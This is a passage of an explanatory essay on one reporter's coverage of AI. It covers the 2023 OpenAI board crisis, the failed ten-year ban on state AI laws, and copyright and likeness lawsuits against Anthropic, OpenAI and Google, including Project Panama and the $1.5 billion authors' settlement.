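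The resemblance between longtermists and accelerationists is real, and it helps to explain why people from both camps ended up building the same technology. But it is little evidence of whether that technology is dangerous. People who share a goal can still disagree about the risks of pursuing it, and here the disagreement has practical consequences. Longtermists generally want governments to slow or supervise the most advanced research, while accelerationists want many competing systems and hope that the good ones will keep the bad ones in check. The objection also doesn't apply to people who fear extinction for ordinary reasons and have no ambition for humanity to spread through the galaxy.

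### The OpenAI board crisis

On November 17, 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman, suggesting that he had been "less than candid" with it, as CJR (2023) recounted. Some directors had ties to effective altruism, and many commentators saw a fight between doomers and accelerationists. OpenAI's executives blamed a breakdown in communication. Emmett Shear, whom the board made interim chief executive, denied that it had fired Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", according to *OpenAI's alignment problem* in Platformer. Microsoft offered Altman a job, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him, and investors pressed for his return. Within a week he was chief executive again, and Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had left the board.

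Oremus does not appear to have published his own article about the crisis, so his view of what it showed about nonprofit control, money and safety is unknown. His closest comment was his advice six months earlier to "be wary of the hero narrative". Platformer observed that the board's refusal to explain itself had made Altman the hero of the story.

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, later found that a series of incidents had led the directors to distrust Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an extract from her book. In one incident, in winter 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved several new features of GPT-4, when it had approved only one. If her account is right, Shear's denial was accurate but incomplete, because the directors could have doubted what Altman told them about safety checks without disagreeing with him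 about how dangerous AI was.

In 2024 Sutskever left the company, followed by Jan Leike, who led its research on controlling future systems. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a group of current and former employees who then accused OpenAI of putting profits and growth first and of using restrictive agreements to keep workers quiet. They were in open dispute with the company, so their account needs some caution. The crisis itself showed only that the nonprofit's directors had the legal power to fire the chief executive but couldn't uphold that decision once employees and investors opposed it.

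### A ten-year ban on state AI laws

Altman had asked for regulation in 2023, but when he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he told the Commerce Committee that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules and that such a patchwork would "slow us down". Oremus, who was then writing the Post's Tech Brief newsletter, covered the hearing and quoted the committee's chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, who warned against letting regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", choke innovation.

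Days later, Oremus's newsletter covered an attempt at preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. He wrote on the social network Bluesky that Republicans had "slipped" a provision into a budget bill that would nullify all state AI laws and ban new ones for a decade, and that consumer advocates and Democrats were "furious". The word "slipped" suggests some disapproval of the method, but he doesn't seem to have said that preemption itself is a bad idea.

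The clause would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. States could still have passed such laws. Oremus's one-sentence summary left out an exception that, according to IAPP's analysis, seemed to spare laws that treat AI like any other technology. For example, a state could not have enforced a rule written specifically for hiring software, but it could probably still have used an ordinary discrimination law against an employer whose software rejected women.

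Supporters wanted a single set of national rules. The Week's *Why do GOP lawmakers want to ban state-level AI regulation?* quotes Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, who argued that inconsistent laws delay innovation and make it harder to offer an AI system across state lines. That is a reasonable argument for replacing state laws with a federal standard, but this clause included no such standard. Congress had passed very little AI law, while state legislatures had considered nearly 700 AI bills in 2024. Marcus called ten years of deregulation "an abdication of responsibility".

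According to PYMNTS, Jan Schakowsky, a senior House Democrat, told the Post that the ban would let companies ignore privacy protections and let deepfakes spread. Half the states already had laws on deepfakes in political campaigns, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). Scott Wiener, the California state senator whose bill on the safety of advanced models had been vetoed by the governor, called the proposal "truly gross". The industry was not united, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also opposed it.

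The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 29 to 24 on May 14, after rejecting a Democratic amendment to remove the clause, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. Republicans had chosen a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, but the provisions of such a bill have to concern the budget. The Senate's version therefore threatened to withhold federal money from states that kept regulating AI. The threat covered billions of dollars for rural internet access until the Senate parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, limited it to $500 million in new funding, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University.

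By then some Republicans had turned against the ban. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* attributed the change to nerves about what might go wrong. The decisive Republican was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Oremus had pointed out that at the 2023 hearing she asked whether a company could train a model on Garth Brooks's songs without paying him. Her state had since passed a law protecting musicians' voices from AI imitation. She negotiated a weaker version of the ban with Cruz, abandoned it, and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate struck it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Democrats had too few votes to stop the bill, and MPR News' *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban* (2025) attributed the ban's defeat to the split among Republicans.

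President Trump then signed an executive order, in December 2025, that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify states with laws it considered too burdensome, and put some of those states' internet funding at risk. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one depended on judges and on the states' need for money. The order also called for a legislative proposal, and Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* discusses the preemption plan that the administration put forward around March 2026. Oremus moved to The Atlantic that spring, and he does not appear to have written there about AI safety, AI companies or AI policy.

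The politics had changed by then. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance had said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, had complained of a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to get rules favorable to itself. Oremus had voiced a less hostile version of this suspicion about Altman, but he used it to ask for kinds of regulation that the industry disliked, while Sacks used it to argue against regulation. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the view that fears about AI were overblown was "then common" among Trump's officials.

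In September 2026, Nolan (2026) found technology leaders split over who should regulate advanced AI, in *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing*. The proposals before Congress that month went well beyond whether Washington or the states should regulate it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu was again promoting a "kill switch" for AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was gathering senators for a briefing on the technology's dangers. Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centers. Cruz now called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that AI needed guardrails.

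## Books, voices and copyright: his reporting on what AI is built from

Judges were the first to answer questions like Marsha Blackburn's about training a model on Garth Brooks's songs, and they had to apply a copyright law that Congress passed in 1976. Oremus has reported on lawsuits over books, newspaper articles and a radio host's voice, each of which raises a somewhat different legal question.

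### Project Panama

In January 2026 the Post reported on Project Panama, a book-scanning project at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In an internal document, Anthropic called the project "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world" and added that it did not want the work known, according to *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic’s Plan to Scan Every Book* (Hershberger, 2026). Anthropic thought there were about 130 million different books, and the plan in the Post's story covered up to two million, or about 1.5 percent of them.

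Anthropic bought printed books, often second-hand, in bulk from distributors and retailers. Contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages to size, scanned them into searchable PDF files and threw the paper away. The company had spent tens of millions of dollars on this, according to the notes for *The quest to ‘destructively scan’ all the world’s books* (2026), a Washington Post podcast episode in which Oremus explained the project.

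Judge William Alsup had already described the buying and cutting of books in a June 2025 ruling. The new documents added the project's name and some of what employees had said about it. According to Literary Hub, some employees saw that tearing up books to train an AI model would seem to prove the industry's critics right.

The documents came from a lawsuit that Andrea Bartz and two other authors brought against Anthropic in 2024. Both sides had filed much of their evidence under seal. On January 15, 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California went through the proposed redactions one by one in her *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), and gave the lawyers until noon on January 21 to file the rest publicly. She often let Anthropic hide the digits in a figure but not the word after them, such as "million". She refused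 to hide a statement that math and science books improve a model's coding, or a message about "dumping" pirated book files "by tonight". She wrote that Anthropic "blew" both of its chances to narrow its redactions in one document about acquiring data.

Oremus also discussed Meta, Google and OpenAI on the podcast, which the Post said covered a "frantic and sometimes clandestine race" for training data. Authors who sued Meta found that it, too, had downloaded books from pirate libraries.

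Oremus pointed out that scanning bought books was seen as more ethical and legally sounder than downloading pirated copies. Anthropic's history supports the legal point. In 2021 and 2022 the company downloaded more than seven million copies from three pirate collections, Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Later the company became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project.

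The ethical half is weaker, because an author earns nothing when someone buys a used copy. Anthropic could also have pursued licenses. Turvey sent publishers "an email or two" about licensing in spring 2024, then let the conversations lapse. Another large technology company soon reached such an agreement with a major publisher.

Like Anthropic, Amazon has bought books for AI training. For 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, reporters hid a tracking device in a book and followed it to an Amazon building in Las Vegas, where the company scans books for that purpose and destroys them. In July, Fortune (2026) interviewed a Dutch rare-book dealer who had received a bulk inquiry by email. The sender never mentioned AI, so the purpose of the inquiry is uncertain.

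### From page to model

Copyright law gives a book's copyright owner the right to decide who may copy it. Training a language model copies text so many times that Anthropic said it could not estimate the number of copies. Alsup described the copying steps in *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Engineers first copied a selected book from Anthropic's digital library into a training set. They then made a second copy without page numbers or repeated headers. Software broke the text into short sequences of characters and replaced each with numbers, called tokens. During training, the software repeatedly copied these tokens as it worked out statistical relationships among trillions of text fragments.

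The authors said the finished model contained one more copy of their books, which it had memorized almost word for word. Alsup assumed they were right. An internal Anthropic document supported them, saying that models "memorize A LOT, like A LOT". But Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users, and the authors did not claim that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing copy of their work.

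### Bought books and pirated books

Fair use lets people copy copyrighted work without permission for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. The purpose counts in the user's favor if it is "transformative", meaning the copy does something different from the original.

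Anthropic argued that it had copied books only for training, and that this purpose excused every earlier step. Alsup instead considered the training copies, the scans of bought books and the pirated library separately.

| Factor | Training copies | Scans of bought books | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For fair use | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
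| Amount taken | For | For | Against |
| Market effect | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup largely accepted the companies' case on training. People have always read books, remembered them and drawn on them to write new ones, and he called it "unthinkable" to charge a reader for each of those uses. Copyright protects an author's expression, but not the methods, concepts or principles that other writers can learn from it. The authors replied that Anthropic didn't strictly need their books, since it could have paid staff writers to produce examples of good prose. Alsup called this a stronger point but held that the copying only had to be reasonably necessary, and that it was, because a model needs billions of words.

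Alsup was less convincing about the market. He assumed that AI would produce an explosion of competing books, and compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. The comparison is weak because AI can produce books far faster than schoolchildren can. He also accepted that a market for training licenses might develop, but said that the law does not entitle authors to it. That reasoning comes close to assuming its conclusion, because whether authors are entitled to such a market depends on whether training is fair use.

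The scans were fair use for a much narrower reason. Anthropic had paid for each printed book and replaced it with one digital copy, which saved space and made the text searchable. There was no evidence that it gave the copy to anyone outside the company. Destroying the paper books, the part of Project Panama that looked worst in public, helped Anthropic in court because it meant the number of copies did not go up.

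The pirated library failed on every factor. Anthropic had kept those books "forever", including ones it had decided not to use for training, and each download replaced a copy it could have bought. The company answered that it might have borrowed books from a library or bought them used, neither of which would have paid authors. Alsup replied that it had done neither. He also doubted that a company could excuse piracy even if it used the files for training immediately and then deleted them, but he didn't need to decide that, which left the question open for other defendants.

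### What the settlement paid for

Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated library. In August 2025, before it began, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*).

The settlement covers 482,460 works, at about $3,000 each before fees and costs. The number of works is far below seven million, partly because the pirate collections held duplicates and partly because qualifying books needed a standard identifying number and a timely copyright registration. Awards for infringement usually start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For this many works, a jury could have awarded from about $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic had a strong reason to settle,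 but the authors also risked losing at trial or spending years on appeals. By April 2026, authors and publishers had claimed 91.3 percent of the works.

Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. In return, the owners gave up claims over its past copying, but they can still sue over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onward. The company also said that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. That statement does not cover Books3 or unreleased models, and Alsup had found that Anthropic used parts of all three collections to train various models.

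The money compensates owners for piracy, so it doesn't set a price for training. The settlement also ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's view of fair use, which other judges are free to reject. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same district, ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had offered too little evidence that training would flood the market with competing works. But he called the comparison with schoolchildren inapt and thought such flooding could often make training unlawful.

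A Delaware judge, Stephanos Bibas, had already rejected a fair use defense from Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material to do the same job as the competitor's product. Ross appealed the ruling. In general, these rulings favor companies that obtain works lawfully and build something that doesn't directly replace them. The question most open to argument is whether AI harms the market for the original works, and better models could strengthen the authors' evidence that it does.

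### The Times against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, before any of these decisions. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Oremus noted in the Post that judges had so far been wary of the argument that merely ingesting copyrighted works is illegal. The Review described two earlier cases that Google won, one over thumbnails it made of an adult site's photographs and the other over its scanning of more than 20 million books into a searchable database. Alsup later relied on both. Oremus was reporting how judges had ruled, and we can't tell from his observation whether he thought they were right.

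The Times also made the argument about ingestion. Mason Kortz of Harvard Law School told Harvard Law Today that one group of its claims concerned the copies OpenAI made when it gathered text from the web. Unlike Bartz and the other authors, the newspaper also argued that ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of its articles for users. According to *Fair Use Friction in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Miami law review article, long passages of a news story may well substitute for the original in a way that a summary of a book does not. Publishers were already worried that they would lose readers to AI search answers.

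OpenAI replied that its models don't typically behave this way, even with prompts like those the Times used. It suspected that the newspaper had told the model to repeat articles or had picked its examples from many attempts. A commentary on JD Supra, a legal writing site, compared this to saying that the dog ate one's homework, which is too dismissive. The model has still produced a copy even if the prompts were unusual, but the need for such prompts affects how much harm the copy causes. Few people would coax an article out of a chatbot, a passage at a time, to avoid paying for a subscription.

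*The New York Times’ Copyright Lawsuit Against OpenAI Threatens the Future* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, defended the companies more broadly. The think tank argued that the complaint misrepresented how language models work. It also objected to the newspaper's demand that the companies dismantle every model trained on its articles, which would have eliminated nearly all the large language models of the time. This is a good argument against destroying the models, but a court that found infringement could order payment instead.

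The companies' better argument is that a model learns from text that millions of people own, any one text adds very little, and negotiating with each owner could cost more than the text is worth. Anthropic made this argument in its own case, and Alsup thought the evidence could support either side. The argument is persuasive for forum posts and obscure websites but weaker for a large newspaper, because OpenAI had signed licensing deals with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer before the Times sued.

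By January 2025 the Times was leading a group of news organizations in court, as Allyn (2025) reported in *'The New York Times' takes OpenAI to court* for NPR. That spring, Judge Sidney Stein allowed their main copyright claims to go forward.

### David Greene's voice

Copyright can protect a recording of someone speaking, but not the sound of the person's voice. So when David Greene, who hosted NPR's "Morning Edition" from 2012 to 2020, sued Google in January 2026, he relied on state laws that let public figures control the commercial use of their likenesses. Oremus reported on the lawsuit in the Post the next month, and The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the story as *He spent decades perfecting his voice* (2026).

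Google's NotebookLM can turn a user's documents into a podcast with two artificial hosts. In fall 2024, a former colleague emailed Greene to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google. Greene listened to the male host and was "completely freaked out". He heard his own cadence, and even the "uhhs" and "likes" he had spent years trying to lose. He objected that he hadn't been paid and that users could make the voice say things he never would.

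Google called the allegations baseless and said it had based the voice on a professional actor it hired and paid. Greene's complaint offered no proof that Google had trained the tool on recordings of him. It cited an unnamed forensic firm whose software gave a confidence rating of 53 to 60 percent that Google had done so. The firm considered that rating relatively high for a comparison between a human voice and an artificial one, but such software is more often used to compare the voices of two real people.

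Even if Google hired an actor, Greene could still win. James Grimmelmann, the Cornell law professor who had also advised Oremus on AI search, pointed to a 1988 case in which Bette Midler successfully sued Ford over a commercial with a singer who imitated her. Greene might not have to prove that Google used his recordings, but he would have to show that enough listeners mistake the voice for his that it damages his reputation or earnings. Ford's imitation was deliberate, though, and Greene has not yet shown that Google meant to imitate him.

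The evidence from listeners is mixed. Mike Pesca, a podcast host, recognized Greene immediately, but he used to work with him at NPR and so is not an ordinary listener. Online, some people named Greene, while others named the technology podcaster Leo Laporte or the hosts of "Armchair Expert". Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, suggested that a jury might hear only a typical anchor's delivery, which the software had learned from many speakers.

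Oremus compared the case with OpenAI's use of a ChatGPT voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's, and with scam advertisements in which a fake Taylor Swift sold cookware. The Johansson comparison is closer, since the scammers meant people to believe they were seeing Swift. He also wrote that the language models behind such tools had learned from people "who were never told their words and voices would be used in that way". This fairly describes how companies gathered text for those models, but if Google's account is true, it does not apply to the actor who supplied NotebookLM's voice.
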